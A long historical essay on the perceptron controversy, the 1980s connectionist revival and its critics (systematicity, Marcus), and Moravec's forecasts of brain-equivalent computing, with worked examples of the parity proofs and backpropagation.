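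A second layer solves the problem. A *hidden unit* sits between the inputs and the output. It receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only if both inputs are 1. The output unit also receives both inputs with weight 1, but its threshold is 0.5, and it receives the hidden unit's signal with weight −2.

| Inputs | Total at hidden unit | Hidden unit's signal | Total at output unit | Answer |
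|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's theorems concern how much of the retina an association unit has to be connected to. They called the largest number of points connected to any one association unit the *order* of the perceptron. People often summarise the book as a proof that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or, but that is not quite right. Rosenblatt's machine already had a layer of association units, and one of these could serve as the hidden unit if it happened to be connected to both points.

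Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to the entire retina. This task, called parity, extends exclusive-or to any number of points. The Mark 1 had 400 points and connected each association unit to at most 40, so no setting of its weights could have computed parity.

The proof relies on symmetry. Rearranging the points doesn't change whether the number of active points is odd, so if one perceptron computes parity, every copy of it with the points rearranged does too. Adding all the copies together gives another perceptron of the same order that computes parity. Its total at the response unit depends only on *n*, the number of active points, and is a polynomial in *n* whose degree is no higher than the order. That total must be above the threshold when *n* is 1, at or below it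 when *n* is 2, above it again when *n* is 3, and so on. On a retina of 400 points it must switch sides 400 times, which takes a polynomial of degree at least 400.

They also studied connectedness, meaning whether all the active points form a single piece. The order a perceptron needs to decide this grows without limit as the retina grows. A simpler proof covers perceptrons whose association units each see only a small patch. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that altering either end joins the pieces but altering both leaves two pieces again. No unit sees both ends, so the effects of the two alterations on the total add together. To answer correctly when only one end is altered, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold in each case. Altering both ends then raises it further, and the perceptron wrongly answers "connected". This is the exclusive-or argument again, with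 the two ends as the inputs.

Researchers already knew that a single trained layer could not compute exclusive-or, and J. K. Hawkins used the example in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of such layers. He thought using several layers was the most attractive remedy, but noted that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between. Minsky and Papert proved general theorems about this known weakness and showed that an ordinary computer program could test for connectedness with very little memory.

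Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, a mathematician, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. This is a good reply if the aim is to model human sight, as Rosenblatt's was, but less helpful to someone who wants a useful machine.

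### The remark about many layers

The theorems apply to perceptrons with one layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with more than one. Near the end of the book they praised the perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity, but saw no reason to think any of these virtues would carry over to networks with many layers. They invited others to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such networks.

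Minsky and Papert called this prediction an intuition. It had no date or probability, and one good result could refute it. That result came in 1986, when researchers showed that back-propagation could train networks with hidden units. All of today's large language models have many trained layers, so the prediction was badly wrong. Minsky and Papert were right to be cautious about the mathematics, though, because back-propagation has no general guarantee like the one Rosenblatt proved for a single layer. They defended much of their criticism in an epilogue to the 1988 edition.

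Block called the single-layer perceptron a "temporary handhold" and thought that the abilities of larger perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored". He turned out to be right, but he had no method for training them. In 1970 Minsky and Papert's hunch had better support than Block's hope, because several capable groups had tried for years to train more than one layer and had failed.

### The field before the book

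Olazaran follows the three main American neural network projects of the early 1960s. Two of them had stopped before *Perceptrons* came out.

| Group | Neural network machine | Situation when the book appeared in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernard Widrow, Stanford University | Madaline | Had moved to adaptive filters and antennas in about 1965 or 1966 |
| Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson, Stanford Research Institute | Minos | Had stopped by 1966 and was building Shakey, the robot that Darrach described in *Life* |
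| Frank Rosenblatt, Cornell University | Mark 1 and its successors | Still building perceptrons, with shrinking funds |

Widrow told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers. The single-layer learning rule he had devised with his student Marcian Hoff, however, was working well in antennas that learned to reject jamming, and he recalled that choosing to pursue that work was easy. When he read *Perceptrons*, he thought its results were "pretty much irrelevant", because his group had already worked on more complicated networks. Nilsson said that his group had gone "pretty much as far as we could go". Peter Hart, who joined the institute in 1966, found that the approach had by then "intellectually run out of esteem".

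Symbolic AI researchers had turned away from neural networks even earlier. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, and wrote that progress in neural networks was "barely discernible". The neural network researcher Michael Arbib later confirmed that the collection had left out such work.

Rosenblatt's money had also run short before 1969. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that its grants were worth $40,000 to $50,000. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), another defence funder, could give hundreds of thousands or millions, but Rosenblatt never obtained money on that scale. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that, well before the book, Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money. Growth in US science spending had slowed from about 1965. An amendment to the 1970 defence budget then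 required the research it funded to have a direct military use, and the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell blamed it for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. Rosenblatt was working on Tobermory, a perceptron that he hoped would see, hear and speak, when he died in a sailing accident on his 43rd birthday, 11 July 1971.

So the book cannot have emptied the field by itself, but Minsky may still have contributed. He had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and in 1961 he wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could "probably never" recognise figures with two separate parts. He had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute, which hired one of his former students when it changed direction. Rosen remembered that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

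Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural network engineer, went furthest in his 1990 textbook, *Neurocomputing*. He described a campaign by Minsky and Papert to discredit neural networks and move their funding to symbolic AI, partly by passing round a draft years before publication. This would explain how a book from 1969 could matter in 1965. But it does not fit well with what Widrow and Nilsson said about their own decisions. Both stressed the technical dead end, and Widrow had no obvious reason to protect Minsky. (He may, of course, have preferred to remember leaving for something better.)

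The book probably had more effect on people who had not yet started working on neural networks. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on them while a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. A few researchers continued through the 1970s, mostly outside the main centres of AI.

### Who told the story, and why

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines why people read the theorems as a verdict on all neural networks. He argues that this "official" interpretation came from the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters gained funding and authority and could present their approach as the only serious one. Specialists at the time had drawn quite different conclusions from the same results. Triple Ampersand (2020) credits Olazaran and the sociologist Trevor Pinch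 with distinguishing the "official-history mode" of describing the dispute from the "research-area mode". The distinction is useful here because researchers never doubted the theorems but disagreed about whether parity and connectedness mattered, and about what to expect from more layers.

Newell and Simon used the official history in 1976, when they cited the lack of competing hypotheses about intelligence as evidence for their own, that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. That is weak evidence if researchers with competing hypotheses had lost their funding.

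Minsky took credit for ending perceptron research while the official history was still accepted. He told Bernstein in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". He said it had been "too good" and had left nothing for students to do. By 1988 neural networks had returned, and the book was being blamed for their earlier decline. Papert wrote that AI had appropriated it as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad", although more than half of it was favourable to perceptrons. Minsky reportedly expressed regret that year for its chilling effect. This shift from credit to blame is a large part of what Olazaran means when he says that the revival led to a rewriting of the official history.

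The story was also useful to funders. A 1988 study for DARPA (formerly ARPA) stated that Minsky and Papert had pointed out the exclusive-or problem, "whereupon" the agency had largely abandoned neural networks. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, of which DARPA approved a first stage worth $33 million. This version makes the agency's long neglect of neural networks look like a sensible response to a theorem, but it is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's account, in which Rosenblatt had never won the agency's large grants.

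Researchers in the revived field drew two different lessons from the same history. C. A. Cruz wrote in 1988 that overblown claims for the perceptron had set neural networks back, and warned current researchers to avoid that danger "at all costs". Grossberg and Hecht-Nielsen blamed the critics. If hostility had caused the decline, the lost years were an injustice and gave little evidence about the quality of the idea. That explanation suited people who had kept working on the idea or were now building companies around it.

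Recent accounts vary in how much detail they keep. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* correctly limits the theorem to one layer of weights and says that Minsky "helped" to dismantle Rosenblatt's legacy. It adds that neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s, while related work continued in engineering schools under names such as pattern recognition. The university course page *Historical Context and Timeline* describes a "devastating critique" and a winter that "nearly killed the field".

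A broader version of the story, which Triple Ampersand reports as the usual view, wrongly blames the book for a decade and a half without any AI research. The decline was in neural networks, while symbolic AI was doing well in the 1970s. Communications of the ACM dates the twentieth-century peak of interest in AI to the 1980s, when companies were buying programs built from hand-written rules.

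## The return of neural networks and its critics, 1986 to 2001

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to refute Minsky and Papert's hunch that adding layers would be fruitless. Paul Werbos had described the method in a 1974 thesis that attracted little attention. The 1986 results gave connectionists a reason to make forecasts again and critics a specific method to attack.

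### How backpropagation works

Rosenblatt's rule could correct only the weights leading directly to the output, where the operator knew the right answer. Nobody can supply a right answer for a hidden unit, so an algorithm that trains hidden units has to work out how much each one contributed to the error.

The algorithm works only if the units respond smoothly. A perceptron's unit switches abruptly from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the switch with an S-shaped curve. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the output, so the algorithm can calculate whether raising that weight would increase or reduce the error.

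The calculation starts at the output. If an output unit produces *y* = 0.6 when the correct answer is *d* = 1, its error signal is (*d* − *y*) × *y*(1 − *y*) = 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096, where *y*(1 − *y*) is the slope of the unit's curve at that point. To get the signal for a hidden unit, the algorithm multiplies 0.096 by the weight of the connection between the two units and by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. If the weight is −2 and the hidden unit's output is 0.5, the result is 0.096 × −2 × 0.25 = −0.048. The minus sign means the hidden unit should have been less active, because it was lowering an output that should have been higher. A hidden unit connected to several outputs adds up the signals from all of them.

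Each weight then changes by a small step size, times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from. The same procedure works for any number of layers, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Repeating the procedure gradually moves the weights downhill towards a smaller error, so researchers call the method gradient descent. It can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point, but Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this was rarely a problem in practice.

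*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume collection that became the standard work of the revival, included a fuller account of the method. The account ends with the claim that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". The evidence came from very small problems, such as exclusive-or, which a network needed 2,232 training steps to learn, or 558 for each of the four possible inputs.

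### What the connectionists predicted

*Parallel Distributed Processing* was mainly a work of psychology. In its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked what makes people smarter than machines. They thought the answer was the brain's architecture, with many simple units working at once, which suits tasks such as perceiving a scene or understanding language. The classic answer from AI had been better software. In a retrospective more than 25 years later, Rogers and McClelland describe the volumes in much the same way, as a brain-inspired framework for understanding cognition.

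Olazaran recorded in 1991 that researchers expected neural networks to have considerable success in tasks that are hard to program with rules, such as recognising patterns and speech. The implied prediction that machines with this architecture would do better at those tasks had no date, but it has come true. Networks were reading handwritten postcodes by 1989 and bank cheques in the 1990s, though they did not overtake the best competing methods in speech recognition until about 2010.

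In a common later account, the connectionists had the right method in 1986 and lacked only data and computing power. Andrey Kurenkov's 2015 history of neural networks quotes Hinton's own list of what had gone wrong. The labelled datasets were "thousands of times too small" and the computers "millions of times too slow", and researchers had also started with badly chosen weights and used the wrong type of unit. This diagnosis has held up well, but it is mostly wrong as a description of what connectionists said in the 1980s.

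The 1986 volumes came closest to a claim about size when Rumelhart and McClelland asked why people are smarter than rats if both have brains made of similar networks. They answered that people have much more cortex, and also a culture that helps them organise their thinking. They did not say that engineers should build much larger networks and expect intelligence to follow.

In his 1989 survey, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton wrote that gradient descent worked well for small tasks. The new challenge was to improve the algorithms so that they converged faster and generalised better, which would let researchers apply them to larger and more realistic tasks. He also estimated that training time on an ordinary computer grew roughly with the cube of the number of weights, because a bigger network needed more arithmetic per example, more examples and more passes through them. A network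 with ten times as many weights would therefore take about a thousand times as long to train. Today's language models go through most of their training text only about once, so the need for more passes has largely disappeared.

In a 2024 interview, Hinton recalled that his student Ilya Sutskever used to say that bigger networks would simply work better. Hinton had thought this "a bit of a cop-out" but now considered Sutskever basically right.

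Other researchers thought that large networks generalised badly. *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* (1987) argued that no network could both implement any function and learn it from a few examples. With *n* yes-or-no inputs there are 2ⁿ possible cases, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules for answering them. Each example settles one case and eliminates half of the remaining rules. A network that treats all rules as equally likely must therefore see every case, which for 20 inputs means about a million examples. The natural remedy was to restrict the network, and Yann LeCun's postcode reader at Bell Laboratories got good results with built-in constraints that reduced the number of free weights.

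*The Multiscale Technique*, a section of a 1990s book on parallel computing, gives the same advice about handwritten characters. Training a very large network directly was slow, and the network tended to memorise its examples. The fear of memorisation turned out to be exaggerated. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could memorise random labels, yet generalised well when the labels were real.

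### The DARPA study

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), which traced the agency's neglect of neural networks to the exclusive-or problem, also came closest to saying that computing power was the main obstacle. It concluded that hardware was "limiting the development of important neural network applications" and that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Widrow directed the study, and its panels heard about 250 presentations in five months, including Minsky's "Progress In Neural Networks?".

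The panels measured networks by how many connections they could store and how many they could process per second. Simulators of the time processed about 10 million connections per second, compared with about a billion for a fly and about 10¹⁶ for a human brain. The panels projected that technology under development would store 10 billion connections and process 10¹² per second within five or six years, by about 1994.

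The study's survey of existing systems complicates its conclusion. The panels heard about 77 applications and found only four in use, all on personal computers. The most commercially successful was a single artificial neuron that stabilised signals on long-distance telephone lines. A network trained on 104 sonar patterns to tell undersea rocks from metal cylinders was right on 90% of another 104. None of these systems used the full capacity of the available computers. The panels attributed this to a lack of funding and expected researchers to use up the spare capacity quickly, but admitted that too little was known about how training time would grow on large, real problems.

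The panels were much less ambitious about what networks would eventually do. They thought networks were highly unlikely to replace databases or systems built from expert knowledge, and expected them to "find a niche". They were right about databases but badly wrong about hand-written rules, which networks have since displaced in speech recognition, image recognition and translation. Jasper Lupo, who commissioned the study at DARPA, was bolder, writing in the foreword that networks would be "the next major advance in computing technology". That prediction looks good now, though he gave no date.

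Affordable hardware did not reach the speed projected for 1994 until 2012. The panels had hoped for gallium arsenide chips and optical devices, but the speed came from ordinary silicon graphics cards. The two cards that trained AlexNet, the image network that won a major competition that year, had a peak speed of a little over 10¹² multiplications and additions per second.

The panels also made the projection conditional on "a balanced technology development program", a condition DARPA met only in part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the agency's initial $33 million was to last 17 months, after which it would look at the results before deciding whether to spend more. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Low IQ Computing* (1989) left out the condition and turned the hardware forecast into one about networks, telling readers that in five years neural networks would only approach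 the complexity of a bee's nervous system.

Some people said in the 1980s that computers were too slow, but none of these texts predicts that existing methods would produce general abilities given enough data and computing power.

### Minsky and Papert's 1988 epilogue

In 1988 Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of their book *Perceptrons*. They wrote in a new prologue that "little of significance had changed since 1969", so they left the text as it was and added an epilogue about the connectionist revival.

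Minsky and Papert had already expressed their doubts about size in the original *Perceptrons* (1969). They wrote that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and that making the system larger or running it for longer usually did not help much. They saw no value in experiments that ignored the limits that would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size". They were also unimpressed by Rosenblatt's guarantee that learning would eventually succeed, because a machine with finitely many settings could also succeed by trying them all. They cared about how much faster than that it learned.

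In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert applied the same test to backpropagation. They described it as an efficient way to calculate a gradient, which made it a form of hill-climbing. Hill-climbing methods repeatedly take whichever small step improves the result, whether that means raising a score or reducing an error. Minsky and Papert thought that many connectionists mistook backpropagation for a way round the known weaknesses of hill-climbing. They feared it was popular partly because people were unfamiliar with how such methods "deteriorate when confronted with larger-scale problems".

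They backed this with a conjecture about problems of high order. Parity, the odd-or-even task from the 1969 theorems, has the highest possible order, because a perceptron can solve it only if some unit examines every input. If the first two of three inputs are 1 and 0, the total is odd when the third is 0 and even when it is 1. A unit that examines only some of the inputs therefore does no better than chance, even if it examines 99 out of 100, so a hill-climber has no slope to follow until it has nearly solved the problem.

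Minsky and Papert predicted that learning parity would become "increasingly intractable" as the number of inputs grew. More generally, they expected gradient descent to do poorly in large networks except on low-order problems, where partial answers give useful hints.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, used exclusive-or to argue that combining tasks in one network can make learning much harder. The network must learn to answer yes to 1 and 0 and also to 0 and 1, and either lesson is much easier to learn alone. In some cases, he wrote, the combined task could be harder than the separate ones by an arbitrarily large factor. He argued that because connectionists had tested only toy problems and had no theory to show that the results would hold at realistic size, their work might be "built on quicksand".

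Papert also rejected the explanation that earlier networks had failed because computers were too weak. The influential new demonstrations, he wrote, ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was largely right, as the DARPA survey shows. The computers of 1970 could have learned exclusive-or if anyone had given them a suitable algorithm. But it didn't follow that computing power would remain unimportant, and Papert misjudged how much it would matter later.

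In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert also proposed an alternative, that a mind might be a "society of mind" made up of many small agents, each solving something close to a toy problem. Engineers build some machines this way. A commenter with experience of control systems, writing on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online essay about this history, says that aircraft electronics and factory controls consist of small specialised programs, but that the approach doesn't extend to large, complex robots.

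### What happened to the conjecture

Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens (1988) tested the claim about parity almost at once. They trained networks with two to eight inputs and found that training time grew roughly as 4ⁿ for *n* inputs. Going from two inputs to eight therefore multiplies the time by about 4,000. By the same formula, training with 30 inputs would take about seventy quadrillion times as long as with two.

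Far larger networks and faster computers did not remove the difficulty. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to train networks to learn the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. With about 30 inputs, the networks did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022) found that gradient descent can learn the parity of *k* inputs hidden among *n*, but that the number of steps grows roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 inputs out of 50, and more than 10 billion ways to choose 10, so the number of steps depends heavily on the order of the problem, as Minsky and Papert said it would.

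A network can avoid the problem by working in steps. If it writes down a running answer after each input, every step depends only on the previous answer and the next input, so finding the parity of a thousand inputs becomes a thousand easy problems. Language models that write out their reasoning can work this way, and this owes more to the step-by-step computation that Minsky and Papert preferred than to size.

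Minsky and Papert's general expectation about large networks failed. Gradient descent now trains networks with hundreds of billions of weights, which write software, translate and prove theorems. A defender could reply that these must all be low-order problems, or that reasoning in steps makes them so. But nobody said this beforehand, and the conjecture can't be proved wrong if every success is counted as low-order. Minsky and Papert had also written in 1969 that learning at a significant rate requires "significant prior structure". But a language model begins training with random weights, and researchers use the same architecture, with small changes, for images and proteins.

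The conjecture was much more specific than the 1969 remark about sterile extensions, but popular accounts usually stop at the theorems about single-layer machines. Bottou (2017), who wrote the foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, thinks that whether the book killed perceptron research is "the wrong question". He would rather know what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network research lacked in the 1960s and 1980s and probably still lacks. Experiments keep confirming at least what they understood about parity.

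### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. Their objection did not rely on the speed of learning.

Their evidence was that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and nobody has to learn the two thoughts separately. Symbolic AI explains this easily. If a mind builds the first thought by applying a rule to separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, it can build the second from the same symbols and rule.

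Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionists had no explanation for why people who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". A network could have a separate unit for each thought, and nothing in its design would ensure that a network with the first unit also had the second. Engineers could wire or train a network to have both, but they could just as easily build one that had just the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks might describe how the brain runs a symbol system, much as circuits run a program, but could not replace the symbols.

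Fodor and Pylyshyn did not predict that a neural network could never behave systematically. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin stated explicitly that connectionists had to explain why minds like ours are bound to be systematic, and that producing a single systematic network would not do this. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would rule out systematicity in all networks, even though they accepted that a network could implement a symbol system. The more modest claim that ordinary training does not guarantee systematicity survives this objection and can be tested.

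Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni devised the best-known test in 2018. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The full set contained 20,910 commands made from a small vocabulary and simple rules. The table gives the networks' best accuracy on commands that were not in the training data.

| What the test commands required | Best accuracy |
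|---|---|
| New combinations, chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

A person who knows "walk twice" and learns what "jump" means immediately understands "jump twice". The networks almost never generalized this way. They did well on random combinations because their training data included very similar ones. This was strong evidence for the modest reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, at least for networks of that type and size.

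In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a much larger model, a version of GPT-3, only 14 worked examples and prompted it to break each command into simpler parts and solve them in order. It got 99.7% of the long sequences right. Pretraining on vast amounts of text and code had supplied much of what the small networks lacked, but the researchers also had to prompt the model to work part by part.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried a different remedy. They trained a standard network on a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of made-up words kept changing, so the network had to work them out from a few examples each time. It then answered correctly about as often as human volunteers did, roughly four times in five, and made similar mistakes. It also handled the "jump" test almost perfectly, but it still failed completely when the required sequences were longer than any in its training.

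In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name it often could not name her son. GPT-4 could easily reverse a relation stated in its prompt, so the failure concerned how training stores facts. People may also recall a fact better in one direction, but an explicit store of facts would not produce this unsystematic pattern.

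Two papers from 2025 drew opposite conclusions. In one, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that standard networks generalised to new combinations when they were large enough, had enough data, and were trained on examples that covered the range of possible tasks well enough. In the networks that succeeded, simple methods could identify the parts of a task from the network's internal activity. That partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought a systematic mind must represent the parts, though they would have wanted the parts to be genuine symbols.

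Tim Woydt and colleagues argued in the same year that Lake and Baroni's 2023 method worked only in a very narrow setting, and that no neural network had yet learned human-like systematicity. They also wrote that Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed that networks inherently lack this ability, which is broader than what the two originally argued and easier to refute. The original argument has a mixed record. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper correctly identified a weakness that ordinary networks showed thirty years later, but scaling and better training have reduced it far more than the paper gave reason to expect.

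### What *The Algebraic Mind* warned about

The psychologist Gary Marcus continued this criticism in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argued that minds need rules that apply to any value of a variable, structured representations, and a way to keep track of individuals separately from kinds. He rejected only the neural networks that tried to do without symbols, and thought a network that worked would have to implement them.

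In one demonstration, Marcus trained a simple multilayer network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only numbers that end in 0. When given 1111, the network answered 1110, where a person would answer 1111. The output unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training, and the weights leading to it learned nothing from the other digits. Networks of that design still have this limitation. Modern language models copy unfamiliar strings easily, because a mechanism called attention lets them move the content of one position to another, whatever that content is. Marcus could fairly say that this resembles an operation on a variable, but the ability came from a change in the network's architecture, and nobody wrote the copying rule by hand.

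Since chatbots became popular in late 2022, Marcus has said that the book warned of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Its relevant argument is that the networks he examined stored every fact in the same weights, so a new fact about one individual tended to spread to similar individuals. A network trained on the fact that a particular aunt had won the lottery might also identify similar people as winners. He saw this as a reason for a mind to keep a separate record for each individual.

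Marcus's observation about shared weights identified a real source of error, and chatbots do give one person's achievements to another. But he was writing about small models of human thought, before these products existed. He did not predict fluent systems that invent court cases or references, and he gave no date or error rate by which to judge a forecast. Hallucinations also have causes that his argument does not cover. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, pointed out that standard tests give no credit for "I don't know", so training towards high scores rewards a confident guess. Marcus described one source of hallucinations two decades before the word became common in this sense, but saying that he predicted them overstates what he did.

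## Forecasts from computing power, 1976 to 2011

While connectionists and their critics argued about methods, a few forecasters paid more attention to the speed of computers. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing to predict when an affordable machine would match the brain.

### Moravec's estimate of 1976

In the mid-1970s, Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle steer itself by television camera. His program needed several minutes to process each picture, so he often had to wait hours to learn whether a change had helped. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he blamed slow computers for much of AI's disappointing progress. He calculated that the machines in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow to match a brain.

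His first calculation concerned vision.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye can process about ten images per second.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting an edge. The visual system therefore performs about 10⁶ × 10 × 1,000 = 10¹⁰ simple operations per second, each on one point of an image.
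3. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, or about 6,250 points per second.
4. Dividing 10¹⁰ by 6,250 gives 1.6 million.

Moravec cut this to 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. His second calculation covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times per second, which gave 40 trillion bits per second, again roughly a million times the PDP-10's maximum rate.

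He wrote that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected the new market for microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold over the next five years and another tenfold over the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small computers, and he predicted that in ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million, "putting human equivalence within reach".

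The 1976 essay's forecast implied human equivalence by 1986, and no such machine existed by then. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) still hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he estimated that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years over the long run. At that rate, the progress forecast for ten years in the 1976 essay would take twenty.

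### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, was Moravec's adviser and doubted his conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that even a billion times more computing power might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas of the time. He also thought that existing computers could reach that level if programmed well enough, though he granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

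McCarthy's best argument was that a slow computer running the right program still gets the right answer but takes longer. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-point image in 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute-force solutions to vision were known, as he claimed, he should have been able to demonstrate one.

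This is a good reply to Moravec's claim, because nobody had such a program. But McCarthy overlooked how much computing it can take to find one. Modern vision systems learn their weights from millions of images, which takes far more computing than processing one image. In 1976 the field lacked both this method and the computing power to use it. McCarthy's belief that the computers of the time were good enough now looks very unlikely. The PDP-10's memory held about 9.4 million bits, while GPT-3's weights take up about 300,000 times as much.

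### How the figures and dates moved

Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988), starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina's functions were well understood, and robot vision programs performed similar ones. He gave the fullest account of this method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions per second.

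In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

| Text | Computation in the brain, per second | Machine that would match it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | 40 trillion bits | $1 million worth of processors | 1986 |
| 1988 book | 10 trillion operations | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
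| 1988 book | 10 trillion operations | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 100 trillion instructions | Machine costing about $1,000 | 2020s |

The forecasts changed most between 1976 and 1988, when the predicted date for an expensive machine moved more than twenty years later. After that, the estimated computing requirement rose tenfold, but the predicted date for a cheap machine hardly changed because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

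The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the one from retina to brain. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay that uses the same figures, calls it "a risky extrapolation". Moravec checked it against chess. He rated Deep Blue at about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the check gives little support to the estimate.

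The hardware forecasts have held up well since 1988. Moravec noted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and reached 10 trillion operations per second. In 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 passed that speed, and by 2025 one costing about $2,000 could do about 100 trillion. Graphics cards are more specialised than the computers Moravec plotted, but they suit neural networks very well.

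Moravec's 1988 forecast for around 2010 concerned the speed of a supercomputer, and he made it conditional on the existing rate of improvement continuing. He also expected machines to surpass people in every important way, but within about fifty years, or by the late 2030s. Retellings have turned the hardware forecast into one about intelligence. AGIRecord, a web list of failed predictions, reports that Moravec confidently forecast computers "with humanlike abilities" by around 2010.

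In 2004 Moravec recalled that a 1974 version of his argument had called for an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars, and explained that no such project followed. That may be true of the 1974 version, but in 1976 he wrote of a million dollars and did not make the date depend on a national project, so the lack of one does not excuse the missed forecast.

### What Moravec expected from learning

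Moravec was slow to see neural networks as the way to use this computing power. In 1991 he listed them, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic, among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s that had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. He expected robots in the 2010s to learn by adjusting numerical weights in response to "pain" and "pleasure" signals, but thought programmers would still write the alternatives the robots chose between.

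By 1998 he gave learning a much larger role. He had noticed that programs for reading printed text used hand-built feature detectors when computers were slow, but learned nearly everything from examples once computers were faster. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large training sets and copy the results into many robots.

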